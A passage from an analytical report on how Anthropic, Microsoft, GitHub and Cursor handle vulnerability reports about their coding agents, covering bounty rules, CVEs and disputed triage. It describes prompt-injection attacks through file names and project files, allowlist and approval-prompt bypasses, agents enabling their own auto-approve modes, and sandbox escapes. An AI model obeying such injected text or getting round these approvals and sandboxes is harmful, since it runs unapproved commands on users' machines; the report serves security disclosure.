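His second reply is persuasive. A person who approves a change to one file has not agreed to a change to another, so a prompt that names the wrong file gives little protection. Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it corrected the terminal version. Its remark about symbolic links is hard to reconcile with its own advisories, several of which concern such links. Anthropic could answer that in those cases Claude Code ignored a rule or never asked for approval, and that users can check where a link leads before they approve. But few people will check a file name that looks ordinary. Google first rejected and later paid for a comparable report, which described how Gemini CLI's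 screen hid the harmful part of a command.

Anthropic took a broader view in 2025. Claude Code used to ask users whether they trusted the files in a new folder, without making clear that answering "yes" let it execute those files with no further confirmation. The prompt had appeared in this case too, and the only fault was in what it told the user. After a researcher reported the problem, Anthropic reworded the question and published an advisory, which GitLab lists without a CVE and Ecosyste.ms labels "high".

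### The bounty policy of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic published rules for a public bug bounty on the platform HackerOne. Minutes later it closed its older vulnerability disclosure programme, which had promised no payment, and sent researchers to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Some researchers could earn money before then, and Anthropic paid $100 in the April case that involved several vendors' agents.

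The policy has no reward table and mentions only one amount, $100, which Anthropic may award at its discretion for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, or for a flaw that a third party fixes. Anthropic once judged a report about the trust question, which it reworded, severe enough for a "high" advisory. It could now treat a similar report as a request for clearer text, worth $100 at most.

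The policy also has a rule for auto-accept-edits mode, in which Claude Code edits files without asking for approval. If another program on the computer later executes a file that Claude Code changed in this mode, Anthropic considers the user who turned the mode on responsible. This exclusion covers only files inside the folder. In February 2026 Anthropic published an advisory, rated "high", for a flaw that let Claude Code write outside the folder in the same mode. CodeAnt AI's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes a later report about files outside the folder, which Anthropic also accepted, with a score of 7.7.

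Anthropic treats reports about a product or feature as "non-core" for one month after its release as a research preview or beta. The policy does not define the term, but it presumably means a smaller reward. New software has many faults that its makers already know about, so the rule may save Anthropic from paying for reports of them. It also discourages research when a product has had the least outside testing. Such a rule would have covered the flaws reported in Gemini CLI and Antigravity within two days of their launch if those products had been Anthropic previews.

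Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by the model, and directs such reports to a separate address. Unlike Google, it does not list prompt injection among the exclusions. This matches its advisories, which treat prompt injection as a step in an attack rather than a reason to dismiss the report.

The programme has paid for at least one approval bypass since then. On 24 July 2026 CodeAnt AI, which makes code review software, reported that Claude Code could control an application on a Mac without the user's approval. According to Jha's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, Anthropic confirmed the flaw and rated it high that day, paid a bounty on 17 August and released a fix on 25 August. On 28 August it told CodeAnt that an advisory and a CVE were in preparation. Jha does not state the amount of the bounty.

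### Closing reports as duplicates of a planned fix

CodeAnt's report concerned control of the screen. Reports of the most familiar kind of approval bypass, in which Claude Code runs a command without asking, are likely to have a different outcome. Anthropic says in its policy that it is working on a "more holistic fix" for these flaws. Researchers may still report them, but Anthropic will probably close a report as a duplicate if the broader fix is going to cover the flaw. It rewards only the first report of a flaw.

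There is a good engineering reason for this. At least eight of the eleven flaws in the table's first row arose because Claude Code misjudged what a command would do. The shell languages used for these commands offer many ways to express the same action, so researchers can keep finding new examples as long as Claude Code uses the same method to judge them. Each report takes time to triage and leads to a patch that the general fix will make unnecessary. Bounty programs also commonly pay only once for each underlying cause, and Anthropic announced its intention openly, so researchers can decide in advance whether the work is worthwhile.

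Anthropic defines the category by a flaw's effect, not its cause, so two flaws in it may have nothing in common except that both let a command run without a prompt. Anthropic decides whether its project will fix a given flaw, and researchers can't check that decision because the company has published neither a design nor a completion date. When Google cited its list of known issues to close Mindgard's report, Mindgard could at least compare the report with the two entries and show that neither applied. Researchers whose reports Anthropic closes have only a one-sentence description of the project to compare them with.

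Anthropic had much stronger grounds for calling a report a duplicate in another case. A researcher named Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as "a duplicate of an internal finding". A spokesperson said in *Even Claude agrees* that Anthropic had shipped a fix on 31 March. SecurityWeek, relying on Guan, dates the fix to a slightly later version in April. Guan was unhappy with the outcome but did not dispute Anthropic's timeline, and anyone could look up the code change. The May policy, by contrast, lets Anthropic close a report before a fix exists and even if nobody at the company knew of that particular flaw.

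Until the general fix arrives, the flaw remains usable and users bear most of the risk. If Anthropic treats a report as a duplicate, it also has less reason to publish a separate advisory. Anthropic shortened its own disclosure deadlines because of the growing chance of rediscovery, as *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) describes. The same reasoning applies here, since other people may already know of a bypass that one researcher has reported, and a run of duplicate reports would be a reason to hurry.

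Anthropic's disclosure rules add to the problem by asking researchers not to reveal that a flaw exists until they have the company's written confirmation, with no deadline for giving it. A researcher could receive no payment and still have to keep quiet until the project is finished. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, when the company reports flaws to others, it generally accepts their judgement of severity but does not let them postpone publication indefinitely.

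Readers cannot tell from the advisories how often Anthropic has closed reports this way. The last CVEs that stack.watch lists for flaws in the table's first row date from 6 February 2026, three months before the policy. Other databases describe later CVEs, but these mostly concern the sandbox. Anthropic may have fixed the command-checking code well enough that researchers find fewer bypasses, or it may be closing their reports without publishing an advisory.

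Grouping related reports under one fix is reasonable, but closing them before the fix exists is harder to defend. Anthropic could keep each report open, test it against the finished fix and pay for any bypass that still works. It would still avoid paying many times for one cause, and researchers would have a reason to keep looking for flaws the fix might miss.

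## Microsoft's and GitHub's decisions on Copilot

GitHub maintains some Copilot products, and its owner, Microsoft, maintains others. Each company triages reports about its own products, so a researcher who finds an approval bypass first has to work out which company to tell. Together, the companies have published CVEs for at least five flaws that let Copilot act without a required approval. They have also rejected two detailed reports from security companies, though in one case GitHub changed the behaviour eleven days after closing the report.

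### Two places to report a flaw

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) handles reports about Microsoft's software, including VS Code and Visual Studio, a separate and older programming tool. It also handles reports about GitHub Copilot Chat, the extension that provides Copilot's agent in VS Code. GitHub says on its bounty page that Microsoft owns and maintains the extension, and asks researchers to send reports about it to Microsoft.

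GitHub's own programme covers Copilot CLI, which runs in the terminal, and the Copilot coding agent, which works on GitHub's servers and proposes changes for a person to review. It also covers GitHub's desktop app, which runs several agents side by side. A report about the coding agent has to show that the agent reached something outside the project it was working on, or that its changes got into the project without the review the project requires, rather than that it bypassed an approval prompt.

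The division between Microsoft and GitHub delayed a report from the security company Tenable by four weeks in 2025. Tenable wrote to GitHub on 9 July about a flaw in Copilot Chat. GitHub replied that it accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that the project's security instructions directed reports to MSRC. It submitted the report there, and Microsoft opened a case the same day. Judging by Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub never mentioned that the product belonged to Microsoft.

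### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft has published a table that its staff use as a guide when rating flaws in AI systems. Microsoft treats prompt injection as a type of vulnerability and rates it by what the attacker gains. A flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if it requires no action from the user and Important if it requires some, such as a single click. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, without severity ratings.

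This is a more generous starting point than Google's exclusion of prompt injection. In the table, Microsoft also cites Rehberger's 2023 work, which came two years before he reported one of the Copilot flaws.

Most approval bypasses in an editor will probably be rated Important, because the agent does nothing until the user types a request, which counts as user interaction. A bypass in an agent that starts by itself whenever a stranger files a bug report would be a better candidate for Critical.

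The table is less helpful on the questions vendors and researchers argue about most. Microsoft does not mention approval prompts, workspace trust or auto-approve modes in it. Nor does Microsoft say whether clicking "approve" on a misleading prompt counts as "some user interaction", which would leave the flaw rated Important, or as a decision that makes the user responsible. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and it reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover as it sees fit.

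### Three flaws that Microsoft accepted

On 12 August 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-53773, a flaw that let Copilot edit a project's settings without asking and so turn on an auto-approve mode for itself. Rehberger reported it on 29 June. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft reproduced the flaw and asked follow-up questions, then told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue and would fix it by August. The fix came in that month's regular security update, 44 days after his report. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported the flaw, and Rehberger thinks another researcher, Ari Marzuk, found it independently.

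Microsoft published a CVE for a flaw that it already knew about and that several people had found. Under Anthropic's policy on duplicates, the flaw might not have received one.

Microsoft rated the flaw Important and scored it 7.8. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12, although Rehberger had demonstrated the flaw in VS Code. A company that scans its computers against this list would miss old copies of VS Code. Microsoft updated the record in February 2026 but did not add VS Code.

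The second CVE, CVE-2025-62453, followed on 11 November 2025. Lam Jun Rong of the security group NUS Greyhats had found a way for Copilot to get around VS Code's protection of sensitive files, and Microsoft fixed it in version 1.105.0. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attacker who puts a malicious file in a project and waits for the user to ask Copilot to review it.

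Microsoft gave this flaw a medium score of 5.0 but rated it Important, as its table would suggest. The score is low because Microsoft assumed, first, that the attacker needed an account with access to the project and, second, that the attacker could alter files but not read them or disrupt the system. The second assumption looks optimistic if the protected files include settings like those in Rehberger's report, where one edit let the agent run any command.

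CVE-2026-65675 is the most informative of the three because it affected only users who had already turned off some approval prompts. Microsoft explains in *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, published on 11 August 2026, that the agent could write files outside the folder the user had opened, and that exploitation "requires the user to be operating the agent in an automatic edit-approval mode". Microsoft rated the flaw Important, scored it 7.1, credited two finders and fixed it in version 1.132.1 of the extension, though it could have replied that such users had accepted the risk.

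Microsoft describes the harm as changes to files "that the user did not intend the agent to change". On this view, a user who turns on automatic edits agrees only to edits in the open project. Anthropic sets the same limit for Claude Code. Despite the permissive setting, Microsoft scored the flaw 2.1 points higher than CVE-2025-62453, largely because it now assumed that the attacker worked over a network and needed no account.

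### Tenable's report and workspace trust

Tenable found that Copilot Chat included the names of a project's files in the text it sent to the model, so an instruction hidden in a file name could steer the agent. Tenable rated the issue medium and said the method didn't work every time.

The case moved slowly even after it reached Microsoft, partly because of Tenable. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video on 6 August and again on 12 August, but Tenable saw the messages only when it logged in to Microsoft's portal on 4 September. It sent a video on 10 September. On 3 October, 58 days after the submission, Microsoft answered that it did not consider the finding a security vulnerability. It said the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust, meaning that a user who trusts a folder has accepted what is in it.

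Tenable's own description gives Microsoft a better argument than the one Microsoft used. Tenable showed that a stranger could steer the agent, but not that the agent skipped a required approval prompt. Some of the actions in its demonstration still required the user's approval. Tenable objected that people in agent mode may approve actions quickly without understanding them, and that running a setup script, which its hidden instruction called for, looks normal in many projects. It also tried a version without the script, and noted that an attacker had to choose between adding more files to the project and getting the victim to approve more actions.

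Microsoft expects users to read approval prompts. VS Code's documentation advises them to check the commands, file paths and web addresses in a request against the task they set, and not to rely on the agent's explanation. Prompt fatigue makes that advice hard to follow, but if every prompt that a tired user might approve counted as a vulnerability, a vendor could never close a report about prompt injection.

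The severity table supports the opposite conclusion. An attacker who gets the agent to run a script on the user's computer after a few clicks from the user has arguably performed a privileged action with "some user interaction", which Microsoft rates Important. Tenable could fairly have asked why its finding did not belong in that row.

After the refusal, Microsoft asked to see Tenable's article before publication. Tenable sent a draft on 20 October and said it had reproduced the problem that afternoon. Two days later, Microsoft replied that it was passing the information to its engineers. Tenable nonetheless told its readers to expect no fix.

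### The Copilot CLI report that GitHub closed in a day

GitHub's decision to refuse a report in February 2026 is harder to defend. PromptArmor, a company that tracks security risks in AI products, found that Copilot CLI would run a harmful command without an approval prompt if it was wrapped in a command from the built-in allowlist. The user had not turned on an auto-approve mode or added anything to the allowlist. PromptArmor also confirmed that approval prompts were working by requesting a command that should trigger one, and it did.

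According to *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, PromptArmor submitted its report on 25 February and GitHub closed it on 26 February. GitHub wrote that it had validated the findings but that this was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". It added that it might make the feature stricter in future but had nothing to announce, and that the report was not eligible for a reward.

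When users start Copilot CLI in a new folder, however, it shows a notice that Copilot may execute commands there "with your permission", and GitHub's documentation promised approval prompts before the agent contacted outside websites. PromptArmor's attack bypassed both protections. In GitHub's favour, this flaw existed only on macOS, although PromptArmor said it had found others on Windows and some that did not depend on the operating system. PromptArmor withheld their details because GitHub had not fixed them.

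GitHub then made the feature stricter in version 1.0.3 of Copilot CLI, which stopped treating the command that PromptArmor had used for wrapping as safe to run without approval. Ecosyste.ms (2026) dates that version to 9 March, eleven days after the refusal. The release notes, which NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.3* reproduces, give the change its own line. That line describes the new behaviour accurately, so the fix was not entirely silent, but it does not mention that the old behaviour was a way to run malware. The same release also loosened the allowlist by letting Copilot CLI run certain uses of another command without confirmation.

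GitHub's reply is more puzzling given how it treated a closely related flaw. On 6 March, eight days after closing PromptArmor's report, it published CVE-2026-29783, in which Copilot CLI also misjudged a command as harmless and ran hidden commands inside it without asking the user. In the CVE record, GitHub (2026) names prompt injection through a project's files as a likely route and stresses that the attack worked even when the user's settings required approval. It rated the flaw 7.5, or high severity.

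GitHub (2026) writes in its advisory that the fixed version, 0.0.423, asks for approval when it recognises such a command, and that a further check blocks the dangerous patterns even for users who have turned on an auto-approve mode. The release notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.423* (2026), are vaguer, with a line about prompts for potentially dangerous commands and "additional guardrails for malicious exploits".

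The different treatment meant that an administrator who followed the advisory and updated every computer to version 0.0.423 would have been protected against the flaw it described but not against PromptArmor's, which required updating to 1.0.3. PromptArmor had published its attack by then. As of June 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Github/Copilot package* listed two advisories for Copilot CLI, and neither concerned PromptArmor's finding.

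The other advisory, dated 11 May 2026, covers CVE-2026-45033. This flaw let malicious content in a project folder run commands without the user's knowledge or approval when the agent performed routine version-control operations. GitHub's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026) scores it 8.5.

### Whether one rule explains the decisions

Microsoft's four decisions are consistent with a rule of accepting a report only if a particular control failed. In the three accepted cases, Copilot switched off its own approval prompts, changed files that VS Code was supposed to protect, or wrote outside the folder where the user had allowed automatic edits. In Tenable's case, which Microsoft refused, the approval prompts worked and the attacker needed the user to approve too readily. Four decisions are few, however, and Microsoft may have refused other reports that nobody has published.

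Workspace trust, the reason Microsoft gave Tenable for refusing its report, does not explain why Microsoft accepted the reports of the two 2025 flaws. An attacker could exploit either flaw through a malicious file in a project that the user had opened and presumably trusted, a situation Microsoft describes in its advisory for CVE-2025-62453. If trusting a folder meant accepting whatever its files made the agent do, Microsoft would have had to refuse those reports too.

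On its bounty page, GitHub sets out a rule much like the one Microsoft seems to follow. A report is not eligible if it shows only that untrusted text can influence Copilot's output. A prompt injection may be eligible if it leads to unauthorized actions "without required user confirmation" or gets past an enforced control. GitHub describes the user's role as "Copilot proposes; you decide", and asks researchers to show a change that took effect without the confirmation it normally needs.

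CVE-2026-29783 meets that test, as does a flaw that the security company Orca found in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environments. Hidden text in a bug report could make Copilot leak an access token, giving an attacker control of the whole project. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub patched the flaw after Orca notified it. PromptArmor's report appears to meet the test just as well. GitHub may have adopted the present wording after February, but its general attitude is very unlikely to have changed between refusing PromptArmor and publishing the CVE for the related flaw eight days later.

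GitHub may already have been reworking the check on commands and regarded PromptArmor's example as part of that work. That would explain the phrase "known issue" and be a fair reason to withhold a bounty, but it would not explain why GitHub saw no significant risk in one way of hiding a command from the check and a high risk in another. The restriction to macOS might justify a lower score, but many programmers use Macs. The simplest explanation is that whoever closed the report within a day misjudged it, and the engineers who later changed the software got it right.

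GitHub has since made its position less clear. On 15 May 2026 it published *Raising the bar* (Brown, 2026), a post about reports based on a misunderstanding of where GitHub's responsibility ends. Brown argues that when an attack requires the victim to seek out malicious content, "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". His examples include copying a malicious project to one's computer and asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code.

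GitHub's *Raising the bar* makes an exception for anyone who bypasses an actual security control, but only if the victim did not have to "actively trust malicious content". Read literally, that condition would exclude nearly every approval bypass, including the one for which GitHub had published an advisory, with a severity score of 8.5, four days earlier. The bounty page has no such condition. A researcher reporting a new Copilot CLI bypass would do better to rely on the bounty page, because it is specific to Copilot and the post covers all of GitHub. But a triager who wants to close the report could quote the post.

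### Bounties and the changes of 2026

It is unclear what Microsoft would pay for a flaw in Copilot Chat. Its advisories credit the people who found flaws but don't list payments, and Rehberger mentions no bounty. Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays $250 to $30,000, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*. But Miyashita (2025) writes in *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* that the bounty is meant to secure Microsoft's "Copilot consumer products", such as the chatbot, and an editor extension for programmers probably isn't one of them.

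ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, including those no programme previously covered. Microsoft also has a reward table for open-source software, which offers up to $8,000 for a complete report of improper input validation and up to $800 for an incomplete one. Copilot Chat is open source, so this table might apply to it.

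Microsoft says in its bounty rules for AI products that it does not normally pay for prompt injections that harm only the attacker. This exclusion is narrow and would not affect a typical approval bypass. Microsoft also does not normally pay for types of flaw for which it is already looking into broad mitigations, which could exclude an approval bypass, and researchers cannot easily find out which types those are. Google and Anthropic have similar exclusions, but each has published a description of what its exclusion covers.

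GitHub changed its rewards twice in 2026. Brown announced in May that a report without significant security impact would earn GitHub merchandise instead of money, even if it led GitHub to change its code or documentation. PromptArmor's report would have fallen into this category, because GitHub saw no significant risk in the flaw but still changed the code. The policy makes the judgement of risk more important, because a triager who underrates a flaw now also denies the researcher a cash reward.

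GitHub (2026) made the larger change for reports submitted from 27 July. It replaced its payment ranges with fixed amounts and set up a permanent invitation-only programme that pays more.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public bug bounty payouts are at most half of what they were before, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding used to earn at least $20,000. GitHub can still add a bonus for exceptional work.

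A researcher qualifies for the higher amounts with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. If GitHub's bounty rating matched the "high" in its advisory, reporting a flaw like CVE-2026-29783 today would earn a newcomer $5,000 and an established researcher $20,000, although the danger to users would be the same. GitHub is paying for the finder's record as well as the flaw, which makes sense if its scarcest resource is reviewers' time. It cites a growing queue of reports and says it wants fewer low-effort and AI-generated submissions.

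For the same reason, GitHub now limits researchers whose HackerOne record falls below a certain standard to four reports while they establish themselves. The limit should do little harm to someone with one good finding. It is more awkward for a newcomer who discovers a family of related bypasses, as PromptArmor said it had in Copilot CLI, and must guess which of them GitHub will consider significant.

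GitHub did pay for one Copilot report in the April 2026 case that involved several vendors' agents, before either change took effect.

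## Cursor's decisions on its editor and command-line agent

GitHub and Microsoft publish their rules for judging reports about Copilot. Cursor runs a private bug bounty and said little about its rules until July 2026, when journalists asked about a Windows flaw that a security company had reported seven months earlier. Cursor answered that flaws that depend on malicious content in a user's project generally fall outside its bounty. But it had published CVEs for several such flaws over the previous year, and its handling of three reports in 2026 is hard to reconcile with those CVEs.

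Cursor is an editor, and its maker, Anysphere, is usually called Cursor too. SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion in June 2026, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. The company also makes a separate command-line agent, Cursor CLI.

### Reports that Cursor accepted

In 2025 Cursor did not reject vulnerability reports just because the attack began with a prompt injection. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a flaw that let text from an outside source change Cursor's settings and run an attacker's commands. Abu worked at Aim Labs, which later became Cato AI Labs. Cursor acknowledged the flaw, which was assigned CVE-2025-54135 with a severity score of 8.6, and fixed it in version 1.3.

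A second prompt injection case followed in October 2025, this time in Cursor CLI. An attacker could use an injected instruction to alter a settings file that the agent was supposed to protect. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.1 and says that Cursor had fixed the code but not yet released the fix. Users therefore learned of the flaw before they could update.

Two more CVEs appeared on 4 November 2025, each scored 8.8, for flaws that needed no prompt injection. The security company Cyata had reported one of them, CVE-2025-64106, in the dialog that asks a user to confirm a new tool server. An attacker's link could make the dialog show a familiar tool's name while hiding the commands that would run. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) notes that the victim had to follow the link and accept the server. Cursor still patched the flaw within two days of its discovery, according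 to SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025). Cursor evidently treated the information in the dialog as part of the protection, unlike Anthropic in its later dispute over Claude Code's approval prompts.

CVE-2025-64109 affected Cursor CLI. When a user opened a project whose settings listed a tool server, the agent started that server without warning, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025). The victim only had to copy a malicious project and open it. In July 2026, Cursor cited the same precondition as a reason for closing a similar report.

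The fixed version of Cursor CLI is dated 17 September, 48 days before the publication date in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database. The actual wait for a notice may have been shorter, because Cursor had not released the fix by 3 October, according to the October record for the other Cursor CLI flaw, which lists the same code change.

Cursor took much longer to fix a reported flaw in its allowlist. On 11 August 2025 Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, who later found the Antigravity flaw that Google paid for, told Cursor that some commands escaped the allowlist check and could change what an approved command did. The attack worked even if the user's allowlist was empty. Lisichkin, writing as danusminimus in *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, says Cursor acknowledged the report that month. In September it called the flaw a "systemic issue" and said two major initiatives were under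 way. It released a fix in January 2026, about five months after the report.

Like Anthropic, Cursor preferred a general repair to another individual patch, but it did not close Lisichkin's report as a duplicate of the planned work, and the report led to its own CVE. Cursor could have cited its own guidance as a reason to refuse the report. That guidance, which Lisichkin quotes, calls the allowlist "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible.

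Cursor was slower to fix new problems that researchers found in the tool server dialog in 2026. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* (2026) says that the dialog could still hide part of a command from the user. Cursor closed both of Adversa's reports as duplicates, one of another researcher's report and one of an internal report. Its triager named the cause of the hidden text and dated the original report to 27 April. Adversa could still reproduce the flaw in the newest version on 15 July, 79 days later.

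Closing a duplicate report is normal, and someone at Cursor had evidently taken the original seriously. The delay is still odd, because Cursor had fixed another flaw in the same dialog within two days of Cyata reporting it. Adversa's suggested fix, to show the whole command in the dialog, also sounds simple.

### Cato's two sandbox flaws

From version 2 onwards, Cursor's editor by default ran the agent's commands in a sandbox without asking the user, so the sandbox had to provide the protection that approval prompts used to provide. Cato AI Labs found two ways for an agent following injected instructions to write files outside the project and then disable the sandbox.

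Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026, according to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026). Cursor rejected the reports on 23 February because its threat model did not account for the misuse of connected tool servers. Ravia says Cursor took this position even on standard, harmless servers, such as the official one for Linear, a service teams use to track their work. On 26 February Cato wrote directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened both reports.

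Cursor's reason for the rejection did not fit the flaws very well. A tool server was only one way for the attacker's text to reach the model, and Ravia says a web search result would also have worked. The failure was in the sandbox, which was meant to limit the damage when a model follows bad instructions.

Cursor had also accepted a report of this kind of attack before, from the same research team. In its description of CVE-2026-26268, another sandbox escape, Cursor explains "a malicious agent" as "ie prompt injection". Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists that flaw with a score of 9.9 and a fix in version 2.5, which came before the version that fixed the flaws Cato found.

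Ravia does not report why the security team changed the decision. Probably the first reader considered how the attacker's text arrived, while the security team considered what the sandbox had failed to stop.

Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April, 42 days after the report. It told Cato about one fix the day before the release but did not confirm the other until 1 June. Version 3.0 also fixed CVE-2026-48124, part of Pillar Security's July 2026 findings on several vendors' agents. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) lists that flaw at 8.5.

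The CVE Program published records for Cato's two flaws on 25 June, 84 days after the fix. The records are *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), for CVE-2026-50548, and *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), for CVE-2026-50549. During that time, an administrator who had kept a company on version 2 had no published CVE record for either flaw.

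Cato scores both flaws 9.8, but the CVE records list 9.3 because they use a different version of CVSS. In late June, NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, showed only the 9.3, a version 4.0 score. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) lists both a version 4.0 score of 9.3 and a version 3.1 score of 9.8.

Both scores are based on the assumption that an attack works over a network, takes little effort, and requires no account or user action. According to the CVE descriptions, the victim only has to type "a benign prompt". In February Cursor had rejected the reports on the grounds that the attacker first needed a route to the model, but by June that requirement did not lower either score.

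### Mindgard's Windows flaw

Mindgard, which had disputed Google's decisions on Gemini CLI and Antigravity, had a much longer dispute with Cursor over a flaw in its editor. On Windows, the editor would run a malicious program planted in a project folder as soon as the user opened the folder. The attack needed no prompt injection or request to the agent, so the flaw is more like a failure of workspace trust than an agent misjudging a command.

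According to its *Cursor 0day* (2026), Mindgard emailed Cursor's security address on 15 December 2025. On its *Security* page, Cursor says it acknowledges vulnerability reports within five business days, but Mindgard waited a month for a reply. It sent a reminder on 18 December and finally asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor. Cursor's chief information security officer replied on 15 January and explained that an automatic invitation to the private bounty programme on HackerOne had failed.

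Mindgard submitted the report through HackerOne the same day. On 16 January it learned that triage had closed the report as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report within the day. On 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had received the details.

Mindgard got no substantive answer after that. It asked for news on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote to the security chief on 17 March. HackerOne said on 18 March that it had contacted Cursor, and on 1 April that it had heard nothing. Mindgard told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, and did so on 14 July, 211 days after the first email.

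If Cursor considered the flaw out of scope throughout, a clear refusal in February would have let Mindgard publish five months earlier, and companies could then have blocked the planted program on their own computers. Because Cursor stayed silent, Mindgard kept the details private for more than twice the customary 90 days while it waited for a fix that Cursor may not have been planning.

In Cursor's first public answer, a spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this" and would reply to Mindgard, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Cursor gave its explanation about scope only later.

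### The statement on shared responsibility

Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), a post on the company's forum, says Cursor operates under "a shared responsibility model". Customers decide which projects, prompts, outside content, tool servers, rules and tools they bring into their environment, and Cursor provides controls to help them manage whom and what they trust. Flaws that depend on malicious inputs already in that environment "generally fall outside the scope" of the bounty. A spokesperson gave The Stack nearly the same wording.

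Cursor also called the practical risk limited. The flaw affected only Windows, and only if the planted program had one exact name and was in the project's main folder. The Windows restriction reduces the number of people at risk, but the other two conditions do little to protect anyone because the attacker chooses the program's name and location.

In the same post, Cursor admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner", took responsibility, and said it was changing its process. Cursor apologized only for its communication with Mindgard, not for the seven months in which users were exposed to the flaw without warning.

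Cursor recommended that customers who expect to handle malicious projects use its Workspace Trust setting, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Companies can enforce the setting on all their computers. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) objects that Cursor leaves the setting off by default and that the restricted mode disables the agent, which is the main reason people use the editor. Mindgard adds that Cursor had not shown that the restricted mode would stop this flaw, which took effect while the project was loading.

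The default setting is the weak point in Cursor's appeal to shared responsibility. Cursor says that customers decide which projects to trust, but by default its editor did not prompt new users to make that decision. Mindgard also points out that other developer tools had the same type of flaw, and that their makers assigned CVEs and fixed it by stopping the tools from looking for programs in the project folder.

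Mindgard accepts that Cursor may decide what its bounty pays for, but argues that whether customers are safe is a separate question. Cursor's next step was consistent with that view.

In August 2026 Cursor updated its post to say that the editor now refuses to run a copy of the program from inside the open folder, and that users should install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor did not withdraw its argument about scope, so it still says customers share responsibility for the flaw it fixed.

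It is unclear when users were first protected. A customer wrote on Cursor's forum, in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), that press reports quoted Cursor as saying it had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. The customer's tests suggested that a recent version no longer ran the planted program. But version 3.13.25 was evidently not out by 13 July, since the newest version Adversa could test on 15 July was 3.9.8. Cursor may have partly fixed the flaw in July and completed the fix later.

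The customer needed an official answer because an internal security team had paused Cursor use and, like most such teams, was unlikely to accept news articles as proof of a fix. A Cursor employee replied with a link to the company's statement. The customer then asked whether anything in the editor had changed, so the statement cannot have mentioned a fix at that point.

The August update includes most of what the customer wanted, including the fixed version and a description of the change. But it is only a forum post, so software that scans for vulnerable versions will not find it.

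Such software has to rely on a record from outside the company. VulnCheck, a security company that can issue CVE numbers, reserved CVE-2026-63093 the day after Mindgard's article and published it on 17 July with a score of 8.8. The CVE Program's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) lists as affected only version 3.2.16, for which Mindgard had published logs. A company that relied on this entry could miss every other vulnerable version.

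### Manifold's report on Cursor CLI

On 20 July, six days after Mindgard's article, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Cursor CLI. Cursor CLI can work in a separate copy of a project so that it doesn't disturb the developer's own files. While preparing that copy, it ran a command supplied by the project before asking whether the user trusted the project. The command also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned it on.

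On 23 July, Cursor shipped a build that waited for the user to answer the trust prompt before running the command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Cursor closed the report as informative six days later. It published no advisory, and its July changelog does not list the build. Manifold published its findings on 10 August.

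Cursor told Manifold that it closed the report because an attack required the user to copy or open a project controlled by the attacker, and because Manifold had not demonstrated a way to bypass workspace trust.

Manifold replied that developers use the product to work on copied projects. It also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier flaw that required the same action from the victim and took its harmful settings from a file in the same folder. Manifold argued that the command could do the same things in both cases, although a different file carried it. Cursor released the feature with the new flaw five months after fixing the earlier one.

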